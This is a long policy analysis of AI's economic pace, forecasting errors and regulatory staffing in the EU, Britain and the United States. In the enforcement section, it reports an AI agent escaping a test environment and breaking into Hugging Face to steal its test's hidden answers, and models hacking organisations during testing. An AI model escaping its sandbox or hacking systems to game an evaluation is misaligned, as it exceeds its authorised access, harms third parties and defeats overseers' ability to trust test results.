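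Each stage can only move so fast, and most of the economic benefit comes at the end. Factory electrification is the usual example. Owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with one big electric motor, and saw large gains only when they rebuilt their factories around many small motors, which took decades. Later stages also hold back earlier ones, because some products improve only through use, as self-driving cars had to improve by driving on real roads.

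In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan notes that about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. He estimates the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Each figure is a quarter of the corresponding share of hours, so the estimate amounts to assuming that AI makes those hours 25% more productive. Many adults can therefore use AI while its effect on national output is still too small to notice.

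By November 2026 the emphasis had shifted. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI a "transformative general-purpose technology" and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still think the pace of human and organisational change will determine how quickly its effects arrive. They criticise people who treat existing professions and procedures as fixed and try to fit the technology around them. They also criticise the opposite camp, including many AI company leaders, for assuming that a powerful enough system will overcome every obstacle. They want serious institutional reform, and they want resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, to become central to managing AI's risks.

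Kapoor and colleagues also use medicine as their example. They accept that AI will not cure diseases quickly because clinical trials take years, and ask how to make trials faster, including by testing drugs in computer simulations. Amodei calls for almost the same reform. The two sides largely agree on what a drug regulator should do next year, although they differ a great deal on how soon superhuman AI will matter.

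The normal-technology position's slow timetable depends on institutions being slow, but the reforms its supporters want would remove some of that delay, and AI's effects would then arrive sooner. The reforms may still be a good idea, but a government that carries them out should not also count on having decades to prepare.

The factors that slow AI's effects do not slow all of them equally. Effects on jobs and output follow adoption, since an organisation such as a hospital has to reorganise before AI makes it more productive. Risks from misuse follow capability fairly closely, because a criminal can use a model that finds software flaws without waiting for anyone to reorganise.

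### What the forecasts got wrong

If Amodei and Hassabis are right about speed, forecasters should have been surprised by how fast AI has moved. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, forecasters should have been greatly surprised by laboratory results but only slightly by economic effects. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. These include Todd's own forecasts, many of which came from a forecasting panel he joined in August 2025.

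| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the time a person would need | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
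| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| GDP and employment | No large effect by now (most forecasters) | No large effect |

Todd was more optimistic than most about the two test scores, so the typical error was even larger than the table shows. The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median prediction was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, were among the least accurate. The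 heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that reading their six-month predictions as six to 18 months would have worked well.

Results differed less from forecasts on measures closer to ordinary economic life. AI scored about three times as high on FrontierMath as Todd expected, and reached that score early. The share of work tasks with AI help was about 1.4 times the usual forecast. GDP and employment roughly matched forecasts, which had predicted no dramatic change. Narayanan and Kapoor predict this pattern. Kapoor and colleagues would add that computers can check answers in mathematics and programming. They see much less progress on open-ended work, and in one of their tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers that AI agents had written.

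But ordinary GDP figures in 2026 are weak evidence against Amodei or Hassabis, because both expect the largest effects from systems more capable than today's. Adoption is a better test, because the fast and slow views should first differ in what they predict there. Todd's forecast that AI will be used for 12% of work tasks by 2027 could still be on track. If that means the end of the year, the share would slightly more than double in two years. Growth at the same rate would take it to about 25% at the end of 2029 and just over half at the end of 2031. These figures are a rough upper guide, since adoption usually slows as it approaches its ceiling and using AI for a task falls far short of reorganising a workplace. Even so, they would be hard to reconcile with a wait of several decades.

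Organisations are already adapting to AI more slowly than the people who work in them. The R Street Institute essay cites a study in which only 18% of American school districts reported giving formal guidance on AI in the 2023–24 school year, while another study suggested that 84% of teachers were using AI tools in some way. The two studies may have measured different things, but the gap is too wide for differences in method alone to explain.

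The case that AI is moving extremely fast is strong for its capabilities and fairly good for its adoption. The claim that it will change society as a whole at ten times the pace of the Industrial Revolution is still a forecast.

### How many staff, and how soon

Neither side gives a number of staff, but a faster adjustment would need more of them at once. Suppose a country's adjustment to AI takes 100,000 person-years of inspection, hearings and casework. That would require 2,000 full-time equivalents (FTE), each the work of one person employed full time, if spread over 50 years, but 20,000 if done in five.

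Preparation time makes the difference larger. If both countries spend the first two years passing laws and training people, the slow country has 48 years left and needs about 2,080 FTE, while the fast country has three years left and needs more than 33,000. The delay adds 13,000 people to the fast country's requirement and very few to the slow country's.

The calculation assumes that fast and slow change create the same total amount of work, which probably underestimates the total for fast change. Over 50 years, many clerks whose work disappears will retire without ever seeing a caseworker, but over five years most will still need an income. One advantage of fast change is that many of the posts are temporary, though this also makes them harder to fill.

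The two views also imply different staffing needs. Amodei's testing scheme needs staff before developers release the next generation of models. It may not need many, since only a few companies build models of that size, but the staff must understand the technology and be able to defend in court a decision to block a product. His drug reforms would need people who can write new standards of evidence before applications surge. If large and lasting job losses follow, services for displaced workers would need far more staff than either the testing scheme or the drug reforms.

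On the normal-technology view, most of the people who manage AI would work outside government. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay predicts that controlling AI systems will take up a growing share of everyone's job. That could involve more people than any regulator will ever employ, mostly nurses, clerks and managers who learn the work over decades in jobs they already have. The main task would be training, more than emergency recruitment, though institutions would still need reformers, and resilience would need people in fields such as computer security and public health.

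Heavy spending on preparation is most worthwhile if AI transforms society neither suddenly nor gradually, but at a pace in between. According to the R Street Institute essay, planning for a sudden transformation beyond all human understanding would be close to useless, and existing institutions could probably cope with gradual change. The essay argues that policy matters most if AI transforms the basic structure of society within one lifetime. Todd similarly advises most young people to plan their careers around a transformation somewhat later than the shortest forecasts imply. He weighs the ability they gain with experience against the time they lose to use it.

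A government can apply the same reasoning to hiring without first settling who is right. It can hire people to test advanced models now, mostly experienced staff from neighbouring fields, because the risks of misuse grow with AI's capabilities, which have advanced faster than forecast. It can tie the larger recruitment of trainers and caseworkers to how widely AI is adopted. This plan would depend on the far better statistics on AI's effects on jobs that Amodei wants governments to collect. Because a trained workforce takes several years to build, the government would have to act on an early measure such as the share of work done with AI. If it waited for unemployment to rise, it would start hiring too late.

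## Enforcing AI rules: what regulators do and how many people it takes

The AI Office of the European Commission, the European Union's executive, has 145 staff. About half of them work in the two units that enforce the EU AI Act of 2024. The Act covers AI systems with a particular use, such as sorting job applications, and general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and be built into many products. National authorities check most of the systems, but only the Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models.

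Developers have had to follow those rules since August 2025, but until 2 August 2026 the AI Office could only ask them to cooperate. It can now demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines. Developers judge their own compliance and the Office checks it, so much of the work is asking companies questions and deciding whether the answers are good enough. The aviation approach that Amodei favours would instead require a regulator to approve a product before release.

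### One case from report to appeal

In July 2026 an AI agent running on two OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models for other developers. According to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*, the agent did this to steal the hidden answers to its own test. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had hacked into three organisations during testing (Fortune, 2026). The disclosure came two days before the AI Office's powers took effect.

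*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) sets out several ways a case like this can reach the Office. Developers must report serious incidents. The Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, can send a formal alert. Whistleblowers and companies that build products on someone else's model can also write in. Operations specialists triage incoming messages, keep track of each company and flag missed deadlines, according to the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). Technology specialists also watch the market for unreported problems.

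The next step is a request for information. Someone who knows how a trained model can be stolen has to decide what to ask, and a lawyer has to word the questions so that a vague reply won't be enough. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes two sets of questions. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect their models from theft, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright law. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one, and ignoring that can lead to a fine.

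If the answers are not enough, the Office can evaluate the model itself. It can demand access through a programming interface or to the source code, and can appoint experts from the Scientific Panel to do the testing (Christoph 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). This is the only stage that is mainly technical. Before August, the Office and its outside evaluators had trouble getting access to some advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos. The Office had no legal right to insist on access, so more engineers would not have solved the problem.

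Lawyers then have to decide whether the company broke the law. This is unusually hard in the Hugging Face case because the agent escaped during a test, and the Act generally exempts testing done before a model's release, according to a *New York Times* article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Gardhouse and colleagues note that the duty to report an incident depends on a causal link to the model, but harm involving an agent may come from a combination of the model, the tools it was using and the way somebody set it up. Investigators may need records from several companies to separate these causes.

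If the lawyers find a breach, or the evaluators find a serious risk, the Commission can order the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. Instead of issuing an order, the Commission can make commitments offered by the developer legally binding, much as it does in competition cases. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

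Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The Commission, not the case team, makes the final decision, which has political consequences. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that when Brussels announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. The company can then appeal to the EU's courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A missing letter or a badly recorded deadline can weaken the Commission's case in court, which is one reason it wants paralegals to keep the files.

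| Step | Who does most of the work | Mainly technical? |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting reports and complaints | Operations specialist | No |
| Request for information | Legal officer, with questions from a technology specialist | No |
| Evaluation of the model | Technology specialist and outside experts | Yes |
| Legal assessment | Legal officer and paralegal | No |
| Order, commitments or fine | Legal officers prepare it and the Commission decides | No |
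| Appeal | Commission lawyers | No |

Real cases are less clear-cut than this table, because the Commission puts lawyers and technologists in the same team from the start. The title "technology specialist" also covers some non-technical staff. The Commission's call for applicants includes social scientists who run surveys on AI's effects, economists who study AI adoption, and auditors. Legal officers need two or three years' experience in a field such as competition or product safety law. A paralegal can qualify with a diploma in document management and two years' relevant work.

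By late November 2026, the two hacking cases had not visibly moved past the request for information. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), reported in October that the Office had sent the requests because the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, relays that the Commission has since asked for more information, including how many incidents there were and what the companies changed afterwards. An open letter from the think tank Pour Demain and other groups urged the Commission to use every enforcement step, up to fines and removal from the market.

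Four months is not slow by the Commission's standards. The closest precedent is its enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, in December 2023, within months of the rules taking effect for the largest platforms, and issued the first fine under that law, €120 million, two years later. But AI developers may release several generations of models in two years, so a case that takes as long could end with a decision about a product nobody uses any more.

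### How many people the AI Office has

Press reports in 2026 gave several different numbers for the Office's enforcement staff.

| Source | Number | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Commission official, quoted by Soares (July) | 145 | The whole AI Office |
| Commission official, quoted by Soares (July) | 34 | Regulation and compliance unit |
| Commission official, quoted by Soares (July) | 38 | AI safety unit |
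| The Next Web (July) | 36 | The unit that evaluates the most advanced models |
| Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI, quoted by Soares (July) | About 35 | People who "work on enforcement" |
| *New York Times*, summarised by Uuk (September) | About 40 | AI safety unit |

Most of these numbers are consistent. The unit that evaluates the most advanced models is the AI safety unit, and a few arrivals or some rounding could explain the differences between 36, 38 and "about 40". An earlier statement fits less well. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told a member of the European Parliament that the unit had "over 40" people, most of them with technical backgrounds. She said this before the official count of 38, so either a few people left in between or she included some whom that count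 left out.

Touzet's figure of 35 is about the size of either unit alone, but too low for the two combined. The lawyers in the compliance unit also work on enforcement, so the best figure for the staff available is 72. They don't spend all their time on cases, since they also write guidelines and advise national authorities. The other 73 people in the Office do other work, such as promoting European AI companies. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* puts the whole Office's responsibilities at well over 100.

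The recruitment announced in the summer of 2026 is for 38 new posts that the Commission has proposed and that depend on the EU's 2027 budget. These posts are separate from the 38 people already in the AI safety unit, and Fortune was premature in writing that the EU was "now expanding" the Office by 38. The Commission's call for applicants mentions about 40 jobs during 2027, which are probably the same posts, rounded. The contracts last one year at first and six at most. If the Commission fills all the posts, enforcement staff will rise from 72 to about 110, though slow procedures and uncompetitive pay could delay that.

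Others want more staff. Five members of the European Parliament from different political groups wrote to the Commission in May 2026 that the Office's resources did not match its future tasks. In the European Business Review, Axel Voss, one of the five, had earlier called for more than 200 people in the two enforcement units by the end of 2025. He based that number on the Digital Services Act team, which Virkkunen had promised to bring up to 200, not on an estimate of the units' work. Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models, a little over twice the present 72 and about 45% more than the 110 the Office would have after the planned recruitment. Christoph, who reports this figure, does not explain how Pour Demain arrived at it.

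### A formula for staffing

An estimate of the workload gives a rough check on these numbers:

**staff needed = (cases per year × hours per case) ÷ hours per person per year available for cases**

Suppose a full-time employee works 1,500 hours a year after holidays, illness and training. If they spend 60% of that time on cases and the rest on guidance, meetings and management, they have 900 hours a year for cases. Britain's first factory inspectors also had limited time for casework.

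The table below applies the formula to the supervision of general-purpose models. All the inputs are assumptions, such as 6,000 hours for a full investigation, which is four people working on nothing else for a year.

| Task | Hours each | Number in a quiet year | Number in a busy year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints and alerts | 8 | 500 | 1,500 |
| Requests for information | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Reviews of a developer's safety report | 300 | 25 | 50 |
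| Evaluations of a model | 1,500 | 10 | 20 |
| Full investigations | 6,000 | 4 | 12 |
| **Total hours** | | **54,100** | **136,200** |
| **Staff needed** | | **60** | **151** |

On these assumptions, the present 72 people can handle a quiet year but fewer than half of the cases in a busy one. The planned 110 would also fall short in a busy year, but Pour Demain's 160 would be enough, with a few people to spare. So 160 is a reasonable number for an Office that runs about a dozen full investigations a year, though this does not confirm the figure, since slightly different inputs would give a different answer.

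The estimate depends most on how long an investigation takes. If the four people need two years instead of one, as the X case might suggest, each investigation takes 12,000 hours. The quiet year then requires 87 people and the busy year 231, more than even Voss asked for. The Office could reduce the workload by accepting binding commitments early or by concentrating, as Touzet advises, on the few companies with the most capable models.

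The formula can also separate technical from non-technical work. If evaluations are entirely technical, along with half of each safety review and a third of each investigation, the busy year would require about 68 technical staff and 83 others. More than half of the work would go to lawyers, operations staff and paralegals, even in the part of AI regulation closest to the technology.

An annual average leaves out two staffing problems. Incidents do not arrive evenly, and the Office had two serious ones within about ten days in July. If it has only enough staff for an average month, a backlog builds up when the Office is most needed. Staff also cannot easily replace each other. A spare paralegal cannot fill in for someone who tests whether a model can carry out cyberattacks.

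### National authorities

Each EU country has to name two kinds of authority. A market surveillance authority checks AI systems already on sale. A notifying authority approves the independent bodies that examine some high-risk systems before sale. High-risk systems are those that could seriously affect people's safety or rights, for example in education or the courts. Some of the people doing these checks will therefore work for private testing firms and will not appear in any count of officials.

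EU countries had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) found that by March 2026 the Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27 countries. The number that had named an authority may have been higher, since governments that had already chosen one could be missing from the list. The delay has done less damage than it might have, because the EU has postponed most duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028.

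The work of market surveillance authorities resembles the old factory inspections more than the AI Office's work does. Their inspectors can arrive unannounced, enter business premises, and buy a product to take it apart. The AI Office also depends on these inspectors. The Commission can fine a company that refuses to cooperate, but it needs national officials to enter premises by force.

In its 2021 proposal for the Act, the Commission estimated that national supervision would take 1 to 25 full-time equivalents per country, depending on what each country already had. That is 27 to 675 across today's 27 members. The range is too wide to give a finance ministry much guidance. A country with an experienced product safety agency could use it to justify adding only one person.

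The formula shows what 25 people could do. From December 2027, certain users of high-risk systems will have to assess how those systems affect people's fundamental rights and send the results to the market surveillance authority. Suppose a country's authority receives 3,000 assessments a year, spends two hours reading each one, and picks 5% for a 100-hour inspection. Reading takes 6,000 hours and the 150 inspections take 15,000. At 900 hours per person, the authority would need about 23 people for this task alone. With 500 assessments a year, it would need about four.

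Legal uncertainty could add to this. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts could not conclusively assign nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI to one of the Act's risk categories. If 40% of the 3,000 files each need another five hours from a lawyer, that adds 6,000 hours, or nearly seven people, and brings the total to 30. The top of the Commission's 2021 range is therefore plausible for a small or medium-sized country, but looks low for a large one. Clearer guidance from Brussels would save time in all 27 countries, so a few good drafters at the AI Office might be more useful than the same number of inspectors.

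The Act gives individuals no right to sue under it, although they can still sue under other EU laws. Gardhouse and colleagues think this leaves supervision almost entirely to the AI Office and the national authorities.

### Enforcement without an AI regulator

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Office, and much of its AI enforcement comes from agencies that apply older laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices whether or not they involve AI. In 2023 it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, and the settlement banned the company from using the technology for surveillance for five years. In 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold AI software to hospitals, over the company's claims about how rarely its product made mistakes.

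Neither case needed a new agency. The investigators already knew how to obtain documents, interview witnesses and negotiate a settlement, and they could bring in technical experts for particular questions. A state can give its existing offices new duties. Under the California law that Anthropic supported, developers report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

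The approach has drawbacks. The FTC had about 1,300 staff in 2024 to cover fraud, privacy and mergers across the whole economy, so any lawyer it assigns to an AI case has to leave other work. Its general power also covers only part of the problem, because a company that makes no false promises and treats its customers fairly could still build a dangerous model. And the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first breach of the general rule, which makes enforcement less of a deterrent.

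It is hard to say how many people enforce AI rules in the United States, because the same investigator may work on a chatbot case one month and a fake charity the next. Counting only people with "AI" in their job titles would miss most of the workforce, while counting everyone at the FTC and in state attorneys general's offices would give a number that is far too high.

### Comparison with older regulators

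Critics of the AI Office's size often compare the office with regulators of other dangerous or important industries. The figures below for those regulators are round numbers for the mid-2020s.

| Regulator | Staff | Main task |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office, two enforcement units | 72 | General-purpose AI models in the EU |
| European Medicines Agency | About 900 | Assessing and monitoring medicines |
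| European Central Bank, banking supervision | More than 1,000 | Direct supervision of about 110 large banks |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | About 2,800 | More than 90 power reactors, and other nuclear material |
| US Federal Aviation Administration, safety staff | More than 7,000 | Aircraft, airlines, pilots and mechanics |

The AI Office has far fewer staff than any of these agencies, but the totals exaggerate the difference. Nuclear and aviation regulators license technology before anyone may use it, whereas the AI Office does not approve models in advance. They also inspect physical sites, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors permanently at power plants. One team in Brussels can examine a model that millions of people use.

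Some of the other figures are too low for a fair comparison because they exclude outside experts and staff. The European Medicines Agency relies on thousands of experts from national agencies to assess drugs, and national supervisors provide much of the staff for the European Central Bank's inspections. The AI Office can call on its Scientific Panel, but Christoph describes the pool of people qualified to evaluate the most advanced models as very small. Counting the Federal Aviation Administration's whole staff of about 45,000 would overstate its regulatory workforce, since most of them run air traffic control.

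The number of staff per supervised company is more informative than the total. The European Central Bank has at least nine people for each large bank, not counting national staff. If about ten companies build the most capable models, the AI safety unit has roughly four people for each, or seven with the compliance unit included. That is fewer than for a large bank, but the gap is much smaller than the gap in total staff. This comparison makes the AI Office look better staffed than it is, because the compliance unit also has to deal with dozens of smaller developers, and AI models change far faster than a bank's business.

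These ratios describe what governments have chosen to pay for, and some of the older regulators may be too large or too small. They are most useful as a warning about Amodei's proposal. If the EU or the United States required approval of every advanced model before release, regulators could no longer choose which companies to look at first, and each delay would keep a product off the market. The staff needed would depend on how many models companies submit and how quickly the law requires an answer. Under the hours assumed above, one safety review and one evaluation for each of 50 models a year would take 90,000 hours, or 100 people, not counting staff to investigate complaints.

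## Advising governments, writing laws and negotiating between states

Regulators can only enforce rules that a government has decided to make. With AI, that decision often starts from a technical finding that ministers cannot check themselves. Someone has to explain the finding, work out what the government could do about it, draft the law and persuade other countries to act too. In November 2026, Britain went through the first of these steps within a few days.

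### How a warning reached the British prime minister

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. Its work includes studying how well AI systems can do AI research, because a system that could build its own successor might improve faster than people could follow. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, briefed Burnham on the growing risks. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes their view that self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

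On 30 November Burnham read the letter's conclusion to a committee of MPs, two days after he had questioned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind about their own research. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he then set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to seek an international agreement when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

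| Step | Who does most of the work | The British case |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Evaluators | AISI studies whether models can do AI research |
| Advice | Policy advisers and directors | A letter to the prime minister |
| Decision | Ministers and their private offices | A cabinet committee and four principles for AI safety |
| Law | Policy officials and lawyers | No bill on self-improving AI yet |
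| International agreement | Diplomats | A "Manchester Compact" planned for the G20 |

De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that AI capabilities "could" advance faster than people's ability to control them, and that they remained "highly uncertain". Burnham repeated both qualifications to the MPs. But in the statement his office issued that day, he said the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point". A foreign official who read only that sentence would think the institute much surer than it is. A large part of a policy adviser's job is to write text short enough for a minister to use without leaving out the uncertainty.

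Ministers cannot wait for the uncertainty to go away. In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) describes their position with a borrowed term, the "evidence dilemma", which is much like the Collingridge dilemma. He recommends that governments agree on triggers in advance, so that stricter controls start automatically once a model shows a certain ability. Officials would then debate the controls before an emergency. Xavier has not tested the scheme, and somebody would still have to judge whether a model had reached the trigger.

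The next step, writing a law, is slower because a law needs definitions that a court can apply. In Britain, policy officials decide what a bill should achieve, their department's lawyers turn this into legal instructions, and a central office of around 50 specialist lawyers drafts the clauses. For a law on self-improving AI, the drafters would have to define "without human involvement". If an engineer approves each new version after reading a one-page summary, a technical expert and a lawyer might disagree about whether that counts as human involvement. The drafters therefore need evaluators they can call, who are patient enough to explain the same thing several times.

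Some findings lead to action without any new law. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that in April 2026 AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model for safety tests, and that it published results six days after the company announced the model. AISI then worked with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's computer security agency, to advise companies and regulators on basic defences, according to a minister's account in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. This response was fast and useful, partly because it needed only advice, but AISI cannot order a developer to delay a launch.

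### What the institute's non-technical staff do

The AI Security Institute (AISI) reported about 250 staff in August 2025, of whom about 90 were technical. The other 160 or so, nearly two-thirds of the total, had non-technical jobs. AISI now says it has more than 100 technical staff but gives no total. If its other teams have stayed the same size, the total is now above 260. The Star reports that the whole institute has "roughly 100 employees", but this is probably a count of the technical staff alone.

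The AI Security Institute says these other teams cover policy, operations and strategy, and that their members have worked in the prime minister's office, national security and start-ups. The institute briefs officials in Britain and allied countries, arranges early access to models with the companies that make them, and has more than £15 million in research grants to give out. This work needs people who can write clearly, negotiate and keep accounts.

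The AI Security Institute has recruited a private secretary, a civil servant who runs a senior person's office and decides which papers that person sees first. It has also advertised for a *Strategy Lead* with a "deep understanding of how Whitehall works", meaning the British civil service, and preferably experience in a minister's office. A good machine learning researcher without that background would probably do the strategy job badly for at least the first year.

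The current directors also come from policy. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) describes de Zoete and Burnikell as long-term technology policy advisers. Their interim predecessor, Adam Beaumont, had been the top AI officer at GCHQ, a British intelligence agency.

For a time, Jade Leung was the only link between the AI Security Institute and the prime minister. She was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, so she could explain a result to him without going through several layers of officials. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would leave both full-time posts at the end of September for personal reasons. The government had not yet chosen her successor as adviser. The November letter suggests that the institute kept its access to the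 prime minister after she left, but an arrangement that depends on one person can fail if that person falls ill or moves abroad.

Parliament has found the institute harder to reach. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained that his committee of MPs had asked in July for a meeting to gather evidence for an inquiry into AI and the future of the workforce, and received no confirmation until September. The date AISI then offered fell in a parliamentary recess. This is one case, from a time when the institute was changing its leadership. But Parliament has to vote on any AI bill, and if the government's experts are too busy to see MPs, the MPs will get more of their information from companies and campaigners.

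Secrecy creates another gap. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* reports that slow, restrictive security clearance can stop experts who have not lived in Britain for long from sharing what they know in classified meetings. A cleared official who understands less of the detail then has to speak for them.

AISI's budget is £66 million a year. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government promised it another £120 million in October 2026. If the institute received that over three years, its annual budget would rise by about 60%.

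### The United States has lost experts it needs

The closest American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. It tests models for national security risks, evaluates foreign models, helps write technical standards and is the main point of contact for AI companies that agree to government testing. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in 2025.

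The Star reports that CAISI will receive about $10 million this year. The British institute, AISI, gets about $88 million a year, nearly nine times as much. The Star's own comparison, with £360 million for AISI, exaggerates the gap because that sum is more than five years of AISI's budget. If an employee costs $250,000 a year including overheads, CAISI's $10 million would pay for 40 people, with nothing left for computing power.

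Even the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, wants a larger CAISI. Its *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026) calls on Congress to increase the centre's funding and protect its work from changes of government.

Other agencies have lost people. In March 2025, the administration closed 18F, a team of fewer than a hundred technologists who built software for federal agencies. The largest loss relevant to AI was at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect federal computers, power grids and water systems from hackers. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reports that CISA has lost roughly a third of its workforce since the start of 2025. The president's next budget proposed cutting up to 766 more posts, about a quarter of the staff.

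CISA now plans to hire more than 300 people, who would need time to learn the work. If 766 posts are a quarter of the agency, the full agency is about 3,000 posts, and the third who left were about 1,000 people. The recruits would replace around three in ten of them. Axios reports that industry contacts no longer know whom to call with information about threats.

Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the Department of Homeland Security's office on weapons of mass destruction under President Biden, connects these losses to AI in *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (Federal News Network, October 2026). She argues that collective action on AI must include rebuilding the government's own expertise, starting now. Testing agreements and international promises do little for a government that has no staff who can interpret the results.

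There is good evidence for part of this. CISA never replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025, and it did not get early access to Mythos when other agencies did. Michael Daniel, who coordinated cyber policy for President Obama, told Axios that the agency lacks "the bench strength" to advise the White House as it once would have. The Brennan Center, a liberal legal institute, objects that the administration's order on testing advanced models does not specify how the agencies involved will be staffed and relies on the Treasury, which knows banking but lacks wider expertise on AI.

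The administration's reasons for the cuts had little to do with AI. Its Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) promised to modernise federal technology and eliminate waste and fraud, according to Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026). The Daily Herald attributes the layoffs at CISA both to the general push to cut payrolls and to Trump's anger at the agency's past warnings about foreign propaganda. Axios also cites his resentment of the agency's former director, who had vouched for the security of the 2020 election. The administration denies that it has weakened the country's cyber defences, and some experts doubted CISA's effectiveness well before the cuts.

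Brookings thinks the cuts may have made it harder for agencies to use AI, because staff came to associate it with losing their jobs. That would weaken the efficiency argument for the cuts. A second Brookings study, *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*, finds that AI use has grown quickly but remains concentrated in a handful of large agencies, and that limited staff capacity is one obstacle to wider use. The administration's Tech Force programme, announced in December 2025, aimed to recruit about 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers, for two-year terms. These recruits can help with software, but they are a poor substitute for someone who has spent ten years learning how water companies handle an attack.

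A government can borrow experts in an emergency, but this works only if a permanent official already knows whom to call and what to ask them. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025) finds that most of the expertise needed for an AI-related national security crisis is outside the US government, and sorts the people needed into eight groups, from model testers to specialists in data forensics. It recommends that agencies start by listing their existing talent and the gaps in it.

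A government with few experts can still make large decisions. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) describes how the US government caused two of America's most capable models to go offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026. A partial measure, such as limiting one dangerous function, usually takes more technical knowledge than a complete shutdown, so a government with less expertise seems likely to choose a complete shutdown more often.

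### What Congress gave up in 1995

Legislators also need advice that does not come from ministers or lobbyists. The US Congress once got it from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created in 1972. By the 1990s the office had about 140 permanent staff and a budget of around $22 million a year. Six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, oversaw it.

The OTA produced around 750 reports and papers. In 1988, for example, it examined the software for President Reagan's planned missile shield and warned of a significant chance that the shield would fail catastrophically in its first real battle. Its studies set out several options and left the choice to Congress. A staff of 140 produced about 33 a year, so each took roughly four person-years, not counting the work of outside experts.

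Republicans won control of Congress in 1994 and closed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) the next year as part of a cut to Congress's own spending. They argued that other bodies could do the same work, and critics complained that OTA studies often took too long to influence a vote. Such delays would be an even bigger problem with AI because the technology changes so fast.

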